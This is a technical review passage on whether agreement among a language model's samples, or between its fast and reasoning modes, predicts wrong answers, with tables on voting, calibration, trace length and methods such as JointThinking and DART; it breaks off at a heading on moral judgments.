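Voting lowers accuracy on a question when the model's most common answer is wrong, because a single sample would sometimes have been right. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this happens by asking two small models each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. Voting over 64 samples was less accurate than taking one sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna had predicted a rate of at least a third and confirmed this on 151 questions set aside for the test.

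Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on some questions outweighed the more numerous losses. The high rate of harm mostly reflects how hard the test was for these models. It counts nearly every question on which the vote is wrong but a few samples are right, and the votes were wrong on 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

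Agreement could have been useful here if it had identified the questions where voting would hurt, but it did so poorly.

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B: majority answer right | Llama-3-8B: majority answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Qwen was more accurate in the highest-agreement group, but Llama was not. Llama's overall accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little correctness beyond chance for agreement to predict.

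Bahuguna also looked at the probability Qwen gave to the letter of its final answer. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next most likely option. By then, the written reasoning had in effect settled the answer. Correct samples had very high confidence slightly more often than wrong ones across questions, but Bahuguna found no such difference between samples for the same question. This confidence therefore can't be used to decide which of two conflicting samples to believe.

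### Where agreement is useful

Agreement works better for deciding when to stop sampling than for predicting correctness. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, or 60% fewer, with the same error rate of 60.3%. It only has to predict which answer would win the full vote. An early consensus on a wrong answer saves as many samples as one on a right answer, because the remaining samples would rarely have changed the result.

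Bahuguna found a similar reduction in samples. The system accepted an answer if at least three quarters of the first eight samples agreed on it, and otherwise took a vote over all 64. This used an average of 40 samples for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and kept accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of always using 64.

Agreement also compares well with other confidence signals that take little compute. On 50 GPQA questions that Ding gave to GPT-4.1 mini, agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its own answer being true, though the confidence intervals are wide. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) found that the entropy of just five answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

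Those figures combine three kinds of task, one of which inflates the results. For prompts such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array", Arana and colleagues used a program to check whether each reply followed the instruction, then measured how much the pass-or-fail results varied. The AUROC was 0.96, but anyone with such a program already knows which replies are wrong. On multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, where the signal used only the answers, the AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.68.

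### Which of these failures a change of mode could repair

When a model's deliberate samples disagree, that is already a sign of possible error, so a fast answer adds little. A fast answer could add the most when the deliberate samples all give the same wrong answer.

Switching modes can expose such an error if the reasoning caused it, as in the Christmas Island example. It could also help when voting lowers accuracy, because the most common answer may be different in the other mode.

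Reasoning about the content of the options might weaken a model's habit of avoiding option D, but the fast and deliberate modes could also share the habit. Shuffling the options tests for it more directly than comparing the two modes does.

Comparing a model's fast and deliberate answers can't expose an error when both rely on the same false belief or the same falsehood in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) rewrote the background passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors, then had three models answer each question 15 times. On many questions nearly all the samples were wrong, including some questions that the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage. Deliberate reasoning might reveal a contradiction in a misleading passage, but because both modes would use the same passage, their agreement would not show that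 it was true.

Whether the fast answer adds anything to repeated sampling is easiest to test on questions where all the deliberate samples agree. Sample agreement gives every such question the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5. Let w be the share of the wrong unanimous answers that the fast answer contradicts, and r the share of the right ones. The AUROC of mode disagreement on these questions is then

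½ + (w − r)/2.

If a model's fast answers disagree with 40% of its wrong deliberate answers and 20% of its right ones, disagreement predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.60. If they disagree with 60% of both, disagreement flags more errors, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it is equally common whether the deliberate answer is right or wrong.

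## What does switching reasoning on do to errors and confidence signals?

Agreement among a model's samples is a poor guide to correctness when the model repeats the same mistake, so it matters whether reasoning makes its wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested this on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, asking each model 1,171 questions eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. The questions came from MATH500, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the AIME and its easier qualifying contest, the AMC.

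With reasoning on, the 8B model wrote an average of 7,066 tokens per answer and the 32B model 5,581. With reasoning off, they still averaged 1,674 and 1,135, so the experiment compares long working with short working rather than with answers given without any working.

### Wrong answers become more alike

The collision index is the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

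C = ∑ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

It compares samples within one mode, whereas the collision rate used earlier compares a fast answer with a deliberate one.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 25. With reasoning off, eight samples give 25 three times, 40 three times, and 15 and 30 once each. Five samples are wrong, so the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. With reasoning on, the samples give 25 five times and 40 three times. The three wrong samples all match, so the index is 1.

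The table gives the average index in each of Althoubi's comparisons and the share of questions that fewer than half of the samples answered correctly.

| Question set | Model | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| MATH500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 12% | 3% |
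| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 79% | 14% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 39% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 19% | 11% |

The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten increasing would be 1 in 1,024. They aren't fully independent, because both models answered the same questions.

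Reasoning also changes which questions count towards the average. Qwen3-8B gave at least two wrong answers to 117 MATH500 problems with reasoning off but to only 25 with it on, and those 25 are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions with at least two wrong answers in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124. The individual results are imprecise, and only three of the nine 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

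Althoubi concludes that reasoning concentrates errors. Reasoning could do this by removing scattered slips, without drawing more answers towards the same mistake. In the invented example, the index rises for this reason alone, as 40 is equally common in both modes. Matching the questions doesn't rule out this explanation. Either way, the model repeats a larger share of the remaining errors.

Althoubi argues that a bias against certain option letters can't explain the difference between modes that share the same weights. But the strength of that bias could depend on the text the model has just written.

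These figures also limit how often a wrong fast answer can match a wrong deliberate one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average match rate can't exceed the square root of the product of the two modes' indices on the same questions. For Qwen3-8B on the matched questions, the maximum is about 0.18 on the AIME and 0.70 on GPQA. When both modes are wrong, they should usually disagree on AIME problems but may often give the same wrong answer on GPQA.

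### Fewer questions on which voting can fail

Reasoning also makes a model wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. Whether the wrong answers match matters only on these questions, because when most samples are right, the right answer wins the vote however the others are distributed.

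The two effects oppose each other. On questions where some samples were right but fewer than half, voting among the 8B model's samples gave the right answer 13.0% of the time with reasoning off and 6.7% with it on. For the 32B model, the figures were 20.1% and 14.9%. These drops would be expected if wrong answers match each other more often with reasoning on, but there were too few such questions for a firm conclusion.

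Althoubi also tested two Olmo 3 models, which reason, and two Gemma 3 models, which don't. On MATH500, a vote of eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made by a single sample, both in the four models or modes with reasoning and in the four without. The average gain in accuracy was 1.1 percentage points with reasoning and 3.5 without, but comparing these gains directly is misleading because a single sample with reasoning was already at least 94.8% accurate, which left little to gain.

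### Agreement and its ceiling

Agreement ranked answers slightly better with reasoning off. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC on MATH500 was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on. On the other four sets combined, it was 0.869 with reasoning off and 0.805 with it on. The corresponding gaps for the 32B model were 0.017 and 0.063. The gap varied between question sets. For the 8B model, AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 0.85 with reasoning off and 0.72 with it on, but on GPQA it was about 0.74 in both modes.

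On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit how high the AUROC can go, because nothing in the model's output distinguishes them from unlucky ones. Suppose a model has accuracy a and a chance g of guessing right, and it either knows an answer or guesses at random. The share of questions it knows is K = (a − g)/(1 − g). At best, a signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one and ranks lucky guesses above wrong answers half of the time. The ceiling is therefore

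(K + ½(1 − K)g) / a.

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA questions right, against 25% expected by chance. By this formula, it answered only 18% of the questions without guessing, more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling on its AUROC was 0.735. Its actual AUROC of 0.605 looks less poor when compared with that ceiling instead of 1. For Qwen3-8B, the ceiling on GPQA was 0.84 with reasoning off and 0.90 with it on, so an AUROC of 0.74 is further below the ceiling with reasoning on.

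The formula doesn't account for questions on which a model always gives the same wrong answer. A model with such errors must reliably answer more of the other questions correctly to reach the same accuracy, which raises the ceiling. These errors would also make agreement less reliable in practice, so they could explain part of a shortfall.

### Confidence doesn't improve the vote

A vote could give more weight to samples that seem more certain. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this with eight models or modes on the five question sets, 280 combinations in all. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and majority votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time. Althoubi didn't test methods that discard low-confidence samples.

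The same signal can also indicate a correct answer in one mode and an error in the other. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from a weighted sum of six signals, including agreement, length and the log-probability of the answer's tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer was less likely to be right when the other five signals were equal.

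This doesn't show that log-probability alone would predict in the wrong direction, because the six signals overlap and the study gives no margins of error for the weights. The 32B model's weight also kept the same sign, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on.

### Why a reasoned answer looks certain

When a model answers immediately, the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend only on the question, x. After reasoning, they also depend on the text of the reasoning, z. The two are related by

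P(a | x) = ∑ P(z | x) P(a | x, z),

where the sum is over all the chains of reasoning that the model might write.

Suppose 60% of a model's possible reasoning chains lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and by the end of each chain the model gives its conclusion a probability of 99.9%. Every reply looks certain, but a new run has a substantial chance of reaching the other answer. The uncertainty is now in which chain the model writes, and repeated sampling can reveal it. In Althoubi's experiment, the entropy across eight answers had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the model, compared with only 0.45 to 0.62 for the entropy of the tokens in a single answer.

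Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, tested vision-language models on whether an object appeared in a photograph. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, the entropy of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong "yes" answers with an AUROC of 0.899. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons first, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.492, no better than chance. The average entropy of the tokens within the reasoning was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.647.

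The two Qwen models have different weights, so this was not a test of one model in two modes. The thinking model gave only 34 wrong "yes" answers, and it gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions. Reasoning also does not always have this effect. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.716. On a harder set of visual questions, answer entropy did slightly better in the Qwen thinking model (0.66) than in the other Qwen model (0.63).

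Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested Qwen3-235B-A22B with reasoning off and on, using the same weights. With reasoning on, the AUROC of the chosen option's probability for predicting correctness fell from 0.73 to 0.56 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran turned into multiple choice, and from 0.71 to 0.54 on MMLU-Pro. The final probabilities after reasoning were often too close to 100% to be useful, so Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and measured the probabilities there. A different cutoff might have given different results.

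An entropy signal can even reverse. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B's output tended to have lower entropy when a mistake was planted, so entropy detected the mistakes with an AUROC of 0.308, below the chance level of 0.5.

### Does reasoning make stated confidence more reliable?

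A model can also state its confidence in words or as a number. Three studies of confidence measured different things. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning improved calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning raised confidence most when the answer was wrong. Kumaran's main result was that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will stand by an answer than of whether the answer is right.

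| Study | Measure of confidence | What the study compared | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated, on a ten-level scale | Ordinary step-by-step answers and long reasoning, mainly in 32B models | Trivia and difficult multiple choice |
| Fu and colleagues | Probability of the chosen option | Direct and step-by-step answers in seven older models | Multiple choice on 57 subjects |
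| Kumaran | Stated, on a ten-level scale or from 0 to 100 | How well confidence predicts correctness and a later decision to withhold the answer | Multiple choice and difficult open questions |

Yoon and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They report a calibration error on TriviaQA of 0.063 with reasoning and 0.207 without. However, all 16 main results for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for QwQ, a separate model, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

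Their experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are better evidence. When they made this model skip its reasoning, its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.150 and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.689. With full reasoning, the figures were 0.042 and 0.782. Accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 72.7%, which explains little of the gain. When the researchers removed reasoning that explored alternatives or backtracked, the calibration error rose to 0.161. Forcing the models to reason for longer did not reliably help, and considering other answers seems to matter more than the length of the reasoning.

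In Fu and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning increased the calibration error in five of the seven models. It rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, the calibration error rose in all seven. Accuracy on those questions could not change because the answers were the same, so the extra confidence made the probabilities less accurate. So when a model's fast and reasoned answers agree, the higher probability of the reasoned answer is not further evidence that it is right.

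Confidence in wrong answers may have risen more than confidence in right answers partly because it started lower. Right answers often already had a probability near 100%, which left little room for an increase.

These results mostly fit together. Yoon and colleagues also tracked the stated confidence of ordinary models as they wrote step-by-step answers. On one set of factual questions, calibration was best before any reasoning and worse by the end, which matches Fu and colleagues' finding. One explanation is that a short chain usually supports a single answer, making it look more certain, while a longer chain may include alternatives that lower unwarranted confidence.

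Kumaran asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, then to choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. The median gap in AUROC across the 16 was 0.16, and models without reasoning had gaps of similar size. Some gap is unsurprising because the same model produces both the rating and the choice.

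This is compatible with better calibration, because a rating can match accuracy more closely and still be a better predictor of the model's own decisions. The studies differ more on how much reasoning helps stated confidence to rank answers. Kumaran found that with reasoning on, Qwen3-235B-A22B's AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.54 on SimpleQA and rose from 0.65 to 0.70 on MMLU-Pro. Yoon and colleagues found a larger gain for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but they used different prompts and questions.

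### The length of the reasoning

The length of the reasoning is another sign of error, and it takes no extra work to measure once a model has given a deliberate answer. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that longer reasoning was more likely to end in a wrong answer. They tested four 32B reasoning models on ten question sets with three prompts each. On average, the AUROC for length was within 0.03 of the AUROC for stated confidence. Putting the two signals on a common scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 cases.

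Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but reasoning length also predicted errors among mathematics problems of similar difficulty. Length was closely related to how often the model wrote words such as "maybe" and "wait", after which the text could easily have gone in a different direction. For OpenThinker2-32B on TriviaQA, the number of times it wrote "maybe" predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.810 for length.

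Devic and colleagues concluded that length becomes a useful signal only after a model is trained to reason, but Althoubi disagrees. On MATH500, the AUROC of length was between 0.84 and 0.93 in all eight models or modes, and it was highest for Gemma-3-27B, which was not trained to reason.

Althoubi attributes the difference to question format. The AUROC of length was 0.76–0.97 on mathematics problems with open answers and 0.52–0.80 on multiple-choice questions, which made up much of Devic and colleagues' test. But length also worked well for OpenThinker2-32B on TriviaQA, where the answers are open. How much working the questions require may therefore matter more than their format. A model without reasoning training can take a few lines or several pages to solve a mathematics problem, but it usually answers a trivia question briefly whether or not it knows the answer.

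Length also needs a different threshold for each kind of question. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 16,058 tokens on AIME problems and 4,896 on MMLU-Pro questions, so a cut-off chosen for one set would not work well on the other. A fast answer is worth generating only if it adds information that the length of the deliberate answer doesn't already provide.

### Comparing confidence between modes

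Fast and deliberate modes each need their own calibration, based on questions with known answers, before their confidence can be used to choose between conflicting answers. Suppose fast answers with a probability of 80% are right 75% of the time, while deliberate answers with a probability of 99% are right 60% of the time. Choosing the higher probability would favour the deliberate answer, even though fast answers at 80% have been right more often.

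Kumaran calibrated the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the log-probabilities of the options by a constant and then converts them back into probabilities that sum to 1. With a constant of 4, a probability of 99% on one of two options becomes 76%. For models without reasoning, the best constant ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, depending on the model and question set. A constant fitted with reasoning on or off may be wrong for the other setting. Calibration also cannot restore a score's lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

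The confidence score also has to be calibrated on questions where the modes disagree. In the earlier invented test, a score calibrated on all 100 questions would give the deliberate answers an average confidence of 80%, although they were right in only 57% of the disagreements.

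## Does agreement between the two modes predict correctness?

Before hybrid models were common, Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, compared immediate and reasoned answers by asking four models each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer before the explanation and once with the explanation first. The idea came from a well-known mistake in which models answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and then justified it. Xie scored the models by how often the two answers matched, and found that this score correlated strongly with accuracy. But a score for a whole set of questions doesn't show which answers to trust. Showing that requires recording, for each question, whether the two answers matched and whether they were right.

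### Agreement on mathematics problems

*Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* provides such a record for mathematics. Its method, JointThinking, runs both modes on a problem and returns the deliberate answer if the two answers match. If they differ, it puts both at the start of a new reasoning block, and the model reasons again before giving a final answer.

The researchers tested six models on GSM8K, MATH500, the 2024 AIME and 40 AMC problems. Two were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The other four, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, were older Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. These four have no fast mode, so the researchers filled the reasoning block with a sentence stating that the thinking was over. The models could still work through a problem in the reply.

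In one AMC problem, a shopper with $43 wants the most expensive shoes he can afford after a 20% discount and a 7.5% sales tax. The 32B model's deliberate answer was $49.94, because it worked out 43 ÷ 1.075 as 39.95 instead of 40. In fast mode it multiplied 0.8 by 1.075, divided 43 by the result and correctly answered $50. Given both answers, it checked them and chose $50.

The table gives one run of each R1 model, calculated from the paper's counts. AUROC here measures how well disagreement identifies wrong deliberate answers.

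| Question set | Model | Modes agree | Correct when they agree | Deliberate answer correct when they disagree | Collision rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 78% | 93% | 44% | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 85% | 95% | 45% | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 14B | 90% | 96% | 37% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 32B | 94% | 97% | 38% | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| MATH500 | 1.5B | 77% | 95% | 24% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
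| MATH500 | 7B | 76% | 95% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| MATH500 | 14B | 75% | 95% | 67% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| MATH500 | 32B | 79% | 93% | 59% | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Agreement predicted correctness. The deliberate mode alone was right on 82–93% of GSM8K problems and 78–88% of MATH500 problems, compared with 93–97% when the fast answer matched. On the AIME and AMC together, the modes agreed in 147 of 280 cases, and the shared answer was right in 143 of those.

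When the two modes disagreed on GSM8K, there was little reason to prefer either answer. For the 32B model, the deliberate answer was right in 32 of these cases, the fast answer in 31, and neither in 22.

The collision rate, which Wang and colleagues' TriviaQA results did not settle, rose with model size on both question sets. When both of the 32B model's answers were wrong, they matched more than half the time. Of its 95 wrong deliberate answers on GSM8K, 42 matched the fast answer. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of errors in larger models. Some of these shared errors could also be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key, which would account for a larger share of apparent errors as models improve.

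### A fast answer or a second deliberate one?

The paper's central claim is that an answer shared by both modes is more reliable than one the deliberate mode gives twice. To test this, the researchers ran the R1 7B model eight times with each kind of pair. On MATH500 they report an error rate of 3.68% for mixed pairs and 5.23% for deliberate pairs. They define this rate as the share of agreed answers that are wrong, but they calculated the published figures as a share of all questions, including those on which the pair disagreed. This favours whichever kind of pair agrees less often.

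The next table divides by the agreed answers instead. Its last column also uses the deliberate mode's accuracy from the paper's main results.

| Question set | Pair | Answers agree | Wrong when they agree | AUROC of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Deliberate and fast | 85% | 4.8% | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | Two deliberate | 88% | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| MATH500 | Deliberate and fast | 75% | 4.9% | 0.76 |
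| MATH500 | Two deliberate | 90% | 5.8% | 0.77 |
| AMC | Deliberate and fast | 58% | 0% | 0.83 |
| AMC | Two deliberate | 83% | 0.8% | 0.95 |
| AIME | Deliberate and fast | 20% | 6.1% | 0.69 |
| AIME | Two deliberate | 37% | 4.5% | 0.85 |

The claim survives on the two large sets, but the advantage is less than one percentage point, and the mixed pairs agree on fewer questions. On MATH500 they leave a quarter of the problems unresolved, while two deliberate answers leave a tenth. As a signal of error, the two kinds of pair are about equally good on GSM8K and MATH500. On the contest problems a second deliberate answer works better, because the fast mode fails on many problems that the deliberate mode solves. (The contest sets are small, and the AIME error rates rest on only three and four wrong answers.)

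The mixed pair's remaining advantage over two deliberate answers might disappear if both methods accepted the same share of answers. Requiring three deliberate answers to match, for example, would accept fewer answers than requiring two and probably let through a smaller share of errors. The paper doesn't test this. The mixed pair's clearest advantage is that it uses less computation, since a fast answer is usually much shorter than a deliberate one. On school mathematics, it gives about the same warning as two deliberate answers.

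### What the second round of reasoning adds

JointThinking's final accuracy depends on both the signal and the second round of reasoning it triggers. The paper compares the method with a majority vote of three deliberate answers and with "thinking twice", in which the model always reasons again after seeing its first deliberate answer. The table gives average accuracy over the four question sets.

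| Model | Deliberate mode alone | Vote of three | Thinking twice | JointThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1.5B | 62.4% | 65.7% | 65.5% | 68.6% |
| R1 7B | 77.4% | 78.9% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| R1 14B | 83.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| R1 32B | 84.2% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.0% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

Extra computation is unlikely to explain JointThinking's lead. It uses at most two deliberate passes and one fast one, and it runs the second deliberate pass only when the fast and deliberate answers disagree, which happened on 6% of GSM8K problems for the R1 32B model. However, the comparison doesn't match the number of tokens. The averages also give the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 1,319 in GSM8K, and AIME accounts for just over half of Qwen3-8B's lead over voting.

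It is harder to tell whether the fast answer is responsible for JointThinking's lead over thinking twice, because JointThinking gives the model two candidate answers and thinking twice gives it only one. A fairer control would use two deliberate answers and start another round only when they differed. The placement of the instructions also affects accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 71.3% on the AIME with the two candidates inside the reasoning block, but only 62.1% with them in the ordinary prompt, below the 65.0% from voting.

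The second round helped some models more than others. The R1 7B model disagreed with itself on 121 MATH500 problems, but a second round on those problems raised its accuracy only from 87.6% to 87.8%, or one extra problem. The R1 32B model did better on GSM8K. It reached 96.3%, above the 95.1% it would have scored by always choosing the right candidate when there was one, so it also solved some problems that both modes had got wrong.

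Outside mathematics, the paper reports only final accuracy, on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, for the two smallest models. JointThinking beat AdaptThink, a method that trains a model to choose its own mode, by 6 to 10 percentage points. These results don't show how often the modes agreed or whether agreement predicted correctness.

### Accepting two matching fast answers

Agreement can also be used to skip reasoning. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, draw two fast answers and accept them if they match. If they differ, the model switches to deliberate mode, with a limit on its reasoning that depends on the entropy of the fast answers' tokens. Since the system never produces a deliberate answer to an accepted question, this is repeated sampling within the fast mode and doesn't test agreement between modes. (Fast-mode sampling is a reasonable choice, given Althoubi's finding that agreement ranks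 answers slightly better with reasoning off.)

Lee and colleagues compared DART with constant thinking 14 times, using three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.2. DART matched or beat constant thinking in 13 of the comparisons while using 32–73% fewer thinking tokens. The exception was Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, where DART scored 69.8% and constant thinking scored 71.5%.

Six of the 13 successes were on programming tasks, where DART used the answer key to judge agreement. Two programs rarely match character by character, so DART ran both and counted them as agreeing only if each passed all the benchmark's reference tests. The same tests graded the final answer, so every accepted program was guaranteed to be graded correct. Lee and colleagues disclose this and estimate its effect on HumanEval, one of the two programming benchmarks. Their check still required prewritten tests, but it used only half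 of each problem's tests to decide which programs to accept. Under that rule, 92.5–98.1% of accepted programs passed the full set, and overall accuracy fell by at most 3.7 points.

The mathematics results don't have this problem, but they come from single runs, and some use only part of a question set. For Qwen3-8B, the difference in accuracy between DART and constant thinking wasn't statistically significant on either MATH500 or OlympiadBench. When the fast and final answers are counted, the saving shrinks to 35% of all tokens on MATH500 and 9% on OlympiadBench. With the smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion weights), DART was 2.0 to 7.5 points less accurate than constant thinking on MATH500.

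Agreement was a good sign that a fast answer was right. Qwen3-8B's fast answers matched on 78% of MATH500 problems, and 90.8% of the matching answers were correct, compared with 76.6% of all fast answers. On OlympiadBench they matched on 52%, and 81.9% of those were correct, compared with 49.8% overall. Requiring three matching answers on MATH500 raised the share correct to 93.5% but reduced coverage to 74%. Asking the model whether its own answer was right worked much less well, catching only 22% of wrong fast answers in a small pilot, whereas disagreement between two answers flagged roughly 69% of them on the full set.

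Agreement was less useful for predicting whether the deliberate mode would be right. Lee and colleagues report a correlation between agreement and deliberate-mode correctness of 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.57 for Qwen3-32B, but their accuracy figures suggest a weaker link. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's fast answers agreed on 390 of 500 problems and were right on 354 of those. Using ordinary deliberate answers for the other 110 brought the total correct to 438, so the deliberate mode solved 84 of the 110 (76%). It solved 428 of all 500 problems, so it must have solved 344 of the 390 with agreement (88%). These counts give a correlation of only about 0.14, and the same calculation for OlympiadBench gives about 0.29. The published correlations may come from different runs or a different grader.

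Of DART's 59 errors on MATH500, 36 came from accepting fast answers that matched but were wrong. Such problems had longer fast answers and higher token entropy than problems where DART correctly accepted the fast answer, so signals such as length and entropy might catch some of these errors.

On multiple-choice questions, the correlation fell close to zero, at 0.13 on ARC-Challenge (school science), 0.06 on MMLU-Pro and −0.009 on GPQA. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small number of options. Two samples also give only a coarse measure of agreement. With 50 samples, Ding found correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 on GPQA, but these were between agreement and the correctness of the same samples' majority answer. The MMLU-Pro result may also be unreliable. Qwen3-8B's fast mode scored only 17.8%, while Carlon and colleagues got 50.4% from Qwen3-14B without reasoning, so the software may have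 misread many answers.

### Beyond mathematics

Studies in other areas mostly report whether each mode was right, not whether the two modes' wrong answers matched. Their results can still set a lower limit on how often agreed answers are correct, because the worst case is that the modes gave the same wrong answer every time both were wrong.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested three models with and without thinking on 149 altered versions of familiar logic puzzles. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2's Instant and Thinking modes on 193 questions from a British postgraduate medical exam. Each mode answered each question three times and was counted as right if at least two answers were correct. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two modes are configured, so they may not use the same weights. The last two columns of the table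 are calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Both right | Only deliberate right | Only fast right | Both wrong | Correlation of correctness | Lowest possible accuracy when modes agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, ChatGPT | 41 | 48 | 3 | 57 | 0.44 | 42% |
| Puzzles, second model | 54 | 33 | 18 | 44 | 0.33 | 55% |
| Puzzles, third model | 44 | 37 | 25 | 43 | 0.18 | 51% |
| Medical exam, GPT-5.2 | 183 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.49 | 98% |

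The correlations on the puzzles are lower than those on TriviaQA (0.57 to 0.65), but both modes failed on 29% to 38% of the puzzles. If both tended to recall the solution to the original puzzle, many of their wrong answers would match, and agreement would be weak evidence of correctness.

On the medical exam, answers the two modes agreed on were almost always right, but so were each mode's answers overall. Disagreement was a poor warning that the deliberate answer was wrong. The deliberate mode was right on six of the seven questions that only one mode got right, and the fast mode also missed three of the four questions that the deliberate mode got wrong. If the modes gave the same wrong answers to those three, checking for disagreement would have caught one deliberate error and raised six false alarms. Reviewers who didn't know which mode had produced an explanation found that the fast mode's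 errors often came from misreading the question or favouring a familiar diagnosis, while the deliberate mode's errors were more varied.

The two modes can also share errors when judging other models' work. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested the same model as a judge with and without thinking. In its ordinary chat category, both modes were right in 93.4% of cases and both were wrong in 2.1%. If each verdict was a choice between two replies, the modes gave the same verdict whenever both were wrong, and the deliberate verdict was right in 97.8% of the cases where they agreed, only slightly more than its 96.1% across all cases.

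Few experiments have directly tested how well agreement between the two modes predicts correctness on factual questions, where hallucination is the main concern. No published experiment seems to have done so for open-ended factual questions.

Many hallucinations are answers to questions that the model should have declined. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models on unanswerable questions with thinking off and on, and found that thinking turned some refusals into attempted answers or claims that the question had a false premise. A change from "I don't know" to a confident answer could be a particularly useful warning, but the replies are hard to classify. Human annotators' agreement was only 0.67 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), even with refusals and claims of a false premise merged into one category.

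### Moral judgments, where there is no answer key

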